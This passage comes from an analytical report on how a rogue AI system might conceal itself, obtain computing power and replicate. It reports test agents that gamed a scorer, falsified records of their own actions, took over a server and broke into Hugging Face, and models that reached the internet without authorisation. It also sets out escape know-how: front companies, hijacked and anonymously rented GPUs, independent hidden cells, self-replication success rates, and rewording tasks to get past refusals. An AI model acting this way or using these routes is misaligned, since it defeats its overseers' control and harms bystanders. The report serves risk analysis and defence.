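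For a rogue system, Scherer's doubts matter even if Bayern is right about the statutes. A company whose existence depends on an untested theory would be in trouble the first time a bank or an opponent in court challenged it. It would still need a human founder, and a court order could freeze its assets as easily as any other company's.

### How far illegitimacy is a policy choice

Bills in twelve US states would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or do something similar, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The main motives are religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. Opposition has been slight. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

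A later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far when it argues that they close the question permanently. The laws take little away from a rogue system, which had no legal standing before. Idaho's statute, quoted in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the legal personality of existing companies, so it does not affect the older front companies that such a system might use.

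Legislators could also choose something between full personhood and none. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, doubts that any current AI system is advanced enough for legal personality. But it expects the option to come up more often and notes that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and duties, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. A law could let registered AI systems own property if they accept monitoring, and take that right away from any that hide, so they would lose more by going rogue. The same law could also change which systems count as rogue, because a system with the right to leave its developer would not be escaping when it left.

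Other disadvantages of illegitimacy are harder to remove by law. People could still refuse to sign contracts with an AI system even if a parliament made those contracts enforceable, and no plausible law would stop the police from pursuing a system that had robbed a bank.

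## What hiding costs an organisation or an AI system

Almost everything an organisation does leaves traces. A message passes through a phone network or a server, a seller keeps a record of each purchase, and a new recruit can reveal what they know. To stay hidden, an organisation can send fewer messages, buy less and hire fewer people, but then it gets less done. The work it forgoes is its concealment cost.

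Staying hidden can severely limit how much an operator can do. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operator. The chance of exposure is about 10% after 100 actions and 63% after 1,000. To keep the total risk below 10%, an operator carrying out a large computer break-in of 17,600 actions would have to stop after 105.

Working slowly doesn't help in this example, because the operator gets through 1,000 actions on average before someone notices, whether that takes a day or a year. Slowness helps if a burst of activity attracts more attention than the same actions spread out, or if companies delete their records before anyone reads them. Speed has an advantage too, because a fast operator can do more before investigators respond to an alarm.

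### The efficiency and security trade-off

Criminologists describe a trade-off between efficiency and security in criminal groups. *The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks* (Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit, 2007) argued that how a group balances the two depends on how often it needs to act. Drug traffickers want a regular income, so they have to keep talking to each other, while a terrorist group preparing a single attack can go months with little communication.

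Their terrorist example was the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, whose contacts the network analyst Valdis Krebs had mapped from news reports. If the hijackers had communicated only through people they already trusted, a message between two of them would have taken 4.75 steps on average. Many who boarded the same plane were more than two steps apart. One arrest would therefore have exposed few of the others, but messages would have travelled slowly. Occasional meetings cut the average to 2.79 steps but risked someone seeing the members together.

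The drug example was a network that imported hashish and cocaine through Montreal. Police listened to its phone calls from 1994 to 1996 and identified 82 traffickers and 28 other people, including investors and accountants. Unusually, the police seized drugs throughout the investigation but arrested nobody until the end. The 11 seizures cost the traffickers an estimated $32 million. The losses must have made the traffickers suspicious, but they could not arrange shipments without talking to suppliers and investors. In a separate study, Morselli and Petit found that the network became less centralised as the seizures continued. It survived two years of surveillance only because the police chose to delay arrests.

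In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro gives another reason why hidden groups communicate more than is safe. Leaders and members often want different things. Some members steal, and others choose targets that reduce public support for the group. Leaders who want to control their members ask for reports and receipts, which become evidence if the police find them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept payrolls and expense accounts, and American forces captured some of them. A leader who does without such records is safer but has less control over what the group does.

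A rogue AI system made up of many copies of one model might need less supervision if the copies shared its aims. It would still have to divide up the work, and the messages needed to do that can also expose it.

### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

Alexey Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes a similar trade-off among three conflicting tasks. Hiding provides security, while improving itself and gathering resources require an escaped AI to act. Turchin argues that competition from other AI projects prevents it from pausing for long. If so, it is closer to the Montreal importers than to the hijackers, because it needs a steady supply of machines and money. A system that planned only one attack, or whose only goal was to keep running, could wait longer.

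Turchin also says that gathering resources distracts an AI from improving itself. This conflict seems weaker than the one with hiding, since an AI with many copies can give them different jobs, although the copies would still compete for the same chips.

Companies already keep large training runs secret, as a reader pointed out to Turchin. Turchin replied that data-centre providers presumably know their customers. But a provider can know a customer's name, how many chips it rents and how much power they draw without knowing what the customer is training. A rogue system operating through a convincing front company might hide the purpose of a large training run from the provider, but it could hardly hide the run itself. Most of the effort and money it spent on hiding would go into the false identity.

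### How the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents working together without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents using this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

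Nobody designed this organisation, but some agents soon began managing others. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced the work of nine back to the newer agent's orders. Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and METR noticed none that lived off the work of others. The agents were more loyal than the followers of Shapiro's terrorist leaders, but they still needed tens of thousands of messages to coordinate.

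They also depended heavily on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them. By then, all 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The agents put a great deal of work into concealment, much of it unnecessary. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. They held back because they assumed that a scorer would check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Most of the board's activity then went into attempts to fake or alter the evidence, until the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. Some agents crashed while learning to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated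 contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

An operator that doesn't know what its opponents can see may spend resources on concealment it doesn't need. Defenders can exploit this by keeping their checks secret. But secrecy is also risky, because uncertainty about the scorer led these agents to attack a bystander.

The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and automated security checks, and hardly ever people. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. However, METR had to rely on AI systems to read most of the transcripts, and it warns that these systems made mistakes and may have judged the agents too charitably.

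### How long the agents went unnoticed

The agents had been using improvised message boards for two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an improvised board |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
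| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server; staff discover that agents have taken control of it and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes and agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in |

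Someone at OpenAI saw the agents' message board within about two weeks, but almost eight weeks passed before staff took the server offline. After the break-in began, OpenAI took nine days to link it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. The agents did not need to hide well, because the people who saw the warnings did not grasp how serious they were.

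Hugging Face reacted faster. Its report *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The company recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a period of four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI tool exposed the intrusion by connecting separate warning signals. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

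The agents' own activity also exposed them at OpenAI. Their network scanning set off the alert in June, the volume of their traffic crashed the server in July, and unusual account activity set off the final alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own break-in, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident.

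OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, and staff had already seen an alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this new rule may matter more than the extra monitoring.

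### What the break-in suggests about lasting concealment

The agents did not need to stay hidden for long. They ran on OpenAI's computers, which recorded their actions and reasoning, and each had a limited budget. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, argues that none of the summer's incidents involved a rogue AI, which is right if the term requires lasting independence from the developer. An escaped copy would leave no such records with its developer, so investigators would have less evidence. But it would also have to leave traces that these agents did not, such as payments for its own machines. The agents made so little effort to hide from people that their exposure is weak evidence about a system that prioritised concealment.

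Deleting the agents' messages did not end the behaviour. The rebuilt server contained none of the old notes, yet agents had a new board running within two days. OpenAI reports that these agents had been trained while an earlier board was in use. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material their predecessors had left on the server and used it to regain control. A group of agents can therefore recover from a clean-up even if none of them stays hidden throughout. A thorough clean-up has to cover the agents still running, what they learned in training, and everything they left behind.

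### Actions that nobody was looking for

Hiding takes no effort when nobody is looking. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the internet during security tests. One happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to Furze. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find all four. The models had little reason to hide, since Anthropic says they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The delay in the January case mostly reflects how little anyone was watching, so it is a poor guide to how long a system could hide from people searching for it.

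In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data and on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

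### Finding one system among many

A rogue system that opens accounts, uses rented servers and sends thousands of automated requests stands out less as more lawful AI agents do the same. OpenAI's staff may have had trouble telling rogue activity from lawful activity in June, when they traced suspicious activity to a test they knew about and let it continue.

Rogue sessions are harder to find when there is more ordinary traffic. Suppose that AI agents run 100 million sessions a day and that 100 of these belong to a rogue system. A filter that catches 99% of the rogue sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 99 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If ordinary traffic grew tenfold, the filter would still produce 99 correct alerts, but with about a million false ones.

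People cannot check that many alerts, and careful checking by AI is expensive. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 on AI analysis during its investigation of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, examining 481 million transcripts would cost nearly $150 billion. Most transcripts are probably much shorter than METR's, and prices may fall, but defenders will still need a cheap filter to select transcripts for closer examination.

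Combining signals, as Hugging Face did, makes such a filter far more accurate. If a session has to trigger two independent filters like the one above, false alerts fall from 100,000 to 100 a day and the filters still catch 98 of the 100 rogue sessions. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because warning signs are rarely independent. A lawful agent that does one unusual thing is more likely to do another.

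Defenders can also use AI to investigate faster. Hugging Face says that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first would not process the attackers' commands, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

The growth of AI traffic probably helps small, slow rogue systems more than large, fast ones. A large system produces many signals that defenders can connect, as the agents at Hugging Face did. A small one may leave too few to stand out, and it can still do damage. Furze describes an attack on an Asia-Pacific government in which at most eight agents took control of 85 accounts and gained access to more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. A large rogue system could try to get the same protection by splitting into small groups that never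 contact one another, but each group would then have to find its own machines and repeat work the others had already done.

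## Getting computing power covertly

A small rogue AI system can run on one rented GPU, while a copy of a leading model may need more than a hundred. The minimum number depends on memory, because the GPUs must together hold all of the model's weights. The following table uses Air and colleagues' rental prices for two data-centre GPUs, the A100 ($1 to $2 an hour) and the faster H100 ($5 to $8 an hour for a pair).

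| Model size | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |
| 122 billion | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2 machines with 8 H100s each | $40–64 | $350,000–560,000 |
| 10 trillion | 20 machines with 8 H100s each | $400–640 | $3.5–5.6 million |

The first two rows describe models that Air and colleagues ran, and the other two are estimates that assume one byte per weight. The smallest model would also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. One trillion weights is the size of Kimi K2, the largest open-weight model that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Developers rarely publish the size of leading closed models, so the last row is a guess.

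Once the weights of a large model are loaded, the same machines can run a few hundred copies at once for almost the same cost as one. Suppose the 20 machines in the last row exchange data at 1 gigabyte per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, and that each token (a word or part of a word) requires 32 kilobytes to pass between them. The connection then allows about 30,000 tokens a second. If actual throughput is half of that and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the machines can run 300 copies for about $1.30 to $2.15 an hour each.

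Training a successor takes far more computing power. It requires roughly six arithmetic operations per token of training data for each weight the model uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its weights for each token, and Liu and colleagues put the training data of a larger Alibaba model at 36 trillion tokens. Training a model like Qwen3-235B on that much data would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 3.3 million hours, which cost $8 million to $13 million to rent. A single machine with eight H100s would take 47 years.

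A rogue system with enough computing power to run may therefore not have enough to train a better version of itself from scratch. It could instead retrain an existing model, which takes less computing power, or download and use a newer open-weight model, though that model might not share its goals.

### Tests of self-replication

Early tests measured the skills for self-replication one at a time. On RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families. But Air and colleagues point out that nobody ran those tasks as one continuous sequence.

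Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole copying process at Fudan University in Shanghai. Of 32 AI systems, 11 set up a working copy of themselves on a second machine. Success rose from 10% of attempts for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. The systems were already allowed to use the second machine, so they didn't have to break in.

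The May 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues, run mostly at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, also required agents to break into a server. A single prompt told an agent to attack a particular web server, find login details there and use them to install a working copy of a model, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not access their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5 instead. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

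| Model carrying out the attack | Model copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
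| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100 | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Some models often refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, though rewording the task as a security contest or a safety test could overcome Qwen's refusals.

Gaining control of a server was often easier than getting a copy running on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. The other runs failed at moving a very large file and configuring software on an unfamiliar machine. Paying customers also want AI agents to do this kind of ordinary technical work, so developers have a strong incentive to make agents better at it.

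Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could spread further. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put a different security flaw on each of three, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the other with one prompt. Without human intervention, the model copied itself to a second machine, that copy attacked a third, and a working copy was running on the last machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

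That was a single demonstration. In a longer series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of first hops, 9% of second hops and 6% of third hops succeeded. At those rates, a system that made one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. A rogue system could try again after a failure, but on a real network each attempt might set off an alarm.

The targets were deliberately weak and undefended, and they stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt gave the agent the target's address and told it to replicate, so the experiment measured its ability to replicate, not its inclination to do so. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, poorly defended GPU servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in practice. But the newest closed model they tested dates from March 2026, so current models would probably succeed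 more often.

### Three ways to obtain machines

A rogue system could hijack machines, rent them under a false identity or get people to buy chips for it. These options differ roughly as follows.

| | Hijacked | Rented under a false identity | Bought through people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Almost nothing | The normal rent, plus the cost of the identity | Chips, a building, electricity and helpers |
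| Scale | Many machines, but few with suitable GPUs | Fairly easy for tens of GPUs, hard for thousands | Thousands of GPUs, with help from insiders |
| Reliability | Poor, since the owner may restart the machine at any time | Good until the provider closes the account | Good once the machines are running |
| Losses | Perhaps half within ten days | Unknown | Probably infrequent, but a raid takes everything on the site |

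### What hijacked machines are worth

Criminals already steal AI computing on a large scale, a practice known as LLMjacking. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, an account of the early attacks by the security company Sysdig, estimates that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, a bill can reach $100,000 within minutes. A thief who runs up charges that fast is unlikely to keep the account for long.

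Some thieves sell the access they steal. Sysdig describes a marketplace that advertised on Telegram and Discord and took payment through PayPal or in cryptocurrency. Customers for stolen access include people whom AI companies have banned and organisations in countries under sanctions. A rogue system would also have trouble buying from lawful providers, but these sellers may not care who their customer is.

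But a stolen login to a commercial model only lets a rogue system give work to someone else's model, on servers where the provider can watch it and cut it off. To run its own weights, the system needs control of a machine. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 openly accessible installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. Many of these may be on home computers or small servers. If one in 100 could run a model with 27 billion weights, there would be 1,750 candidates, and a rogue system would have to compete with human criminals for them. Techzine reports that decoy AI servers attracted an average of 972 attack sessions a day between December 2025 and January 2026.

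*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, October 2026) describes an agent designed to do its reasoning on hijacked AI models, using other people's computing power. The security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the agent's full instructions. The design lets the agent take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and gives it about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing passwords and reinfecting machines that their owners have cleaned. A separate request contained a hidden script to install software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero.

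The people behind this agent pay nothing for its reasoning and have no account that an AI company could ban. However, the decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the attackers wanted the agent to do but not how well it worked. The agent was also a tool that humans built and directed, not a rogue AI system. The evidence for mining on hijacked AI infrastructure in general is firmer. Microsoft (2026) observed intruders installing mining software through Kestra, a program that businesses use to automate their work.

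Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computers earns very little. In a 2022 threat report, Sysdig estimated that one gang, TeamTNT, earned about $8,100 from mining that cost its victims around $430,000, or $1 for every $53 the victims lost. At that ratio, a thief would earn between 38 and 60 cents an hour from an eight-GPU machine that rents for $20 to $32 an hour. The ratio is old and would vary with the hardware and the price of the coins. Still, a rogue system would probably gain far more from running on a stolen machine, which saves it the full rent, than from mining on it.

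However, owners quickly take hijacked machines back. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a rogue system loses half of its hijacked machines every 10 days, only an eighth remain after 30 days. That is a monthly loss rate of about 88%, compared with the 2% assumed in the earlier examples of growth.

Such a system would have to capture about seven new machines a day to keep 100. If it captured ten a day, it would level off at around 144 machines. If owners took one day to react instead of ten, it would level off at about 14. Copying is fast enough to replace the lost machines, since each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, but the system may run out of suitable targets.

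The 10-day figure comes from ordinary break-ins and is too short because it leaves out intruders who were never caught. But most intruders do not keep a company's most expensive chips running at full power, and the owner of a busy GPU server may notice within hours that it has slowed down. An intruder could avoid this by using the GPUs only when they are idle, but would get less done.

### Renting under a false identity

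Renting computing power avoids most of these losses, but someone has to be the customer. Know-your-customer rules require banks to check who their clients are, while cloud companies have generally faced weaker requirements. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Under that proposal, a rogue system renting through an American front company would have passed as a domestic customer.

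Small rentals attract little attention. One buyer said no one checked their identity when they rented three machines with eight H100s each, enough to run a model with a trillion weights. Some markets also let customers rent spare GPUs from their owners and pay in cryptocurrency. This has led to the claim that a rogue system no longer faces any barrier to getting compute.

That claim is close to the truth for small amounts of compute. A system with cryptocurrency could rent a few GPUs from a seller who asks no questions, and switch to another seller if its account were closed. But even if the payment is anonymous, the seller still controls the machine and can switch it off, inspect what is running or copy the weights. The GPUs may also be spread across many owners with slow connections between them, which is a serious problem for a training run, though it matters little for a 27-billion-weight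 model on a single GPU.

Large purchases are much harder to make anonymously. Few sellers have a thousand connected GPUs to spare, and those that do usually negotiate a contract and want to know that the customer will keep paying. Identity checks that applied only to large customers would therefore limit a rogue system's growth, even if the system could avoid them while it was small.

### What chip smuggling shows

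The best evidence that hidden buyers can obtain hardware in bulk is the smuggling of large numbers of AI chips into China despite American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that researchers know of just over ten smuggling schemes and have to guess how much they are missing. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is, the total is ten times the known amount.

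The typical method is a front company. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same pattern in four American prosecutions. A company with a respectable name buys the hardware, its paperwork lists a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment. One of the companies was a Florida estate agency. Prosecutors charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty.

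Other schemes allegedly had help from inside the industry. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they are accused of using fake equipment to mislead an inspector. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers in August. One of the nine was a senior manager at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The 130 servers would hold 1,040 GPUs if each had eight, the usual number.

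A rogue system could try to hire the same brokers, but it would be a much worse customer than a Chinese technology company because it has no premises to deliver to and no staff to install the machines. The smugglers also depend on delivering to a country whose authorities have little interest in seizing the chips, and a rogue system might not find one.

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced another arrest in October. But most of these prosecutions came after the servers had been shipped, and a conviction does not bring the chips back. For a rogue system that had already received its hardware, the greater danger would be that an arrested broker would tell the police where the hardware was.

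### Checking where chips are

American legislators want exported chips to have a way to prove their location. In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals, and would give it up to a year after the law took effect to impose the first requirements.

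Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues favour measuring how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem more distant. In more than 10 million scenarios that the researchers simulated, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than this method. They add that the signals have serious limitations and that inspections would still be useful for following up suspicious results.

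The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

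The inspection rules could weaken the law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the March version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A company that knows the date can move or borrow servers beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the allegations about fake equipment at Super Micro support the concern.

Export licensing rules are also becoming stricter. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries will require a licence, except for some US-based companies.

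These measures would do little against a rogue system that used chips where they were supposed to be. Location checks show which country a chip is in, not whose program it is running, so a hijacked server in Ohio would pass. The checks would mainly affect a system that bought smuggled hardware. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect to a network. That would make unregistered machines much less useful, but a hijacker could still use a machine whose owner had a licence.

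### How far a hidden system could grow

People who study escaped AI systems disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Some argue that an escaped system would be at an enormous disadvantage in compute, because it would have to keep pace with AI companies while using only the hardware it could hide. Stopping it from committing crimes might be hard, they argue, but stopping it from spending the proceeds on large amounts of compute would be easier.

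The chip figures support this view. CSET equates the 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026, which implies that each has between 225,000 and 450,000 chips. A rogue system with 100 eight-GPU machines would have 800 GPUs, less than half a percent of the number in one such supercomputer. If it could connect them well enough for training, the $8 million to $13 million run described earlier would occupy all of them for about six months. A run forty times as large, costing several hundred million dollars, would take 19 years.

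Others accept that an escaped system would stay small but doubt that anyone could get rid of it. GPUs are spread around the world, and many are in gaming computers or small companies that nobody tracks. A system could work through separate cells, each with its own suppliers and one or a few eight-GPU machines, which can fit in an ordinary office building. Even if defenders have a 90% chance of finding any particular cell within a year, the chance that at least one of 20 independent cells survives the year is 88%.

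The cells might not be independent, however. Copies of one model are likely to choose similar suppliers and make similar mistakes, so defenders who capture one cell could learn how to find the rest. A system could vary its methods, but it would have to work out and test each one, and the cells could not easily pool their hardware for training.

The two views are compatible, because defenders might hold a rogue system to a tiny share of the world's compute and still never remove it. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system can do with a few hundred GPUs and on whether lawful AI development keeps advancing. If governments agreed to stop training stronger models because the risks were too great, a hidden system that ignored the agreement could start to catch up. Governments able to enforce such a pause could presumably also restrict the supply of GPUs, but they would find it harder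 to stop dozens of machines in unknown locations than a lawful AI project with employees, offices and a large electricity bill.

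## How illegality raises prices

The illicit premium is the extra amount someone pays for a good or service because the buyer, the seller or the good is illegal. It determines the price multiple *m* in the earlier growth formula. Most of the evidence comes from cocaine and heroin, whose prices police and researchers have recorded for decades.

### The theory of risks and prices

The standard account is *Risks and Prices* (1986), by the economist Peter Reuter and the policy scholar Mark Kleiman. It assumes that people sell drugs to make money and that almost anyone can enter the trade. New sellers keep joining until dealing pays no better than their other options, after allowing for its dangers. The price then just covers the sellers' costs, including those that the police and other criminals impose.

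Seizures work much like a tax. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) gives the example of police who seize a third of all drugs every year. Dealers respond by shipping 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram customers use, and they add the cost of the lost drugs to the price.

Dealers also charge for the risk of prison and violence. Employers pay miners and deep-sea divers more than construction workers for similar work because mining and diving are more dangerous. If a dealer would want $500,000 to serve a prison term and has a 50% chance of serving one, the dealer will want to earn an extra $250,000 for taking that risk. Dealers who take it earn the same extra amount whether or not they go to prison.

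### What the price of cocaine pays for

Caulkins and Reuter divided the cost of supplying cocaine to American users in 1990 as follows:

| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering fees | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
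| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

The last two rows show that 57% of the price was compensation for danger. Most of the cost of importing was also compensation for danger. A courier firm would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same trip.

Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, put the figure for physical risk at about 40%, but this is the least certain of the figures. It relies on data from Washington in the late 1980s, when drug violence was near its peak. Dealers don't record this cost, so researchers have to estimate how much money people would want in return for accepting a given chance of injury or death.

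Illegality also makes the work inefficient. Dealers dilute and pack drugs by hand because police could find and seize machines, even though simple machines would be far cheaper. Caulkins (2026), in *A budding science of illegal markets*, compares nine kinds of illegal market and finds that organisations defying a government rarely own expensive equipment. A typical illegal drug laboratory holds a few tens of thousands of dollars' worth of glassware and chemicals. Factories that make counterfeit goods are one partial exception, because they could also be making legal goods, so finding the factory does not prove a crime. GPU servers also have legal uses, so a rogue system could own expensive hardware more safely than a drug gang could, as long as nobody discovered what the hardware was running.

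A later set of prices follows a kilogram of pure cocaine from the farm to the street:

| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of the final price added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export, Colombia | $2,400 | 1.3% |
| Import, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 13.6% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 6.6% |
| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 77.9% |

More than three-quarters of the price comes from the last stage, where sellers spread their risks over very small quantities. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a smuggler who wants $5 million a year for taking the risk and a street dealer who wants $50,000. If the smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year and the dealer sells half a kilogram, the smuggler must add $10 to the price of each gram and the dealer must add $100.

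A rogue AI system may pay its helpers the highest premium on small illegal purchases, unless they are so small that the seller runs no real risk. A broker who risks prison to supply a single server has to recover the whole cost of that risk from one sale, while a broker supplying a thousand servers can spread it across all of them and charge much less for each.

Economists disagree about how much a cost increase early in the supply chain raises the final price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border control raises the border price to $75,000. If later dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5%. If their own costs rise in proportion to the value of the drugs they handle, for example because more valuable drugs attract more thieves, the street price could rise by 50%. The evidence is mixed, but Aziani (2026),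 in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, favours the first view, under which doubling cocaine's export price would barely change what users pay.

### How much of the price is due to prohibition

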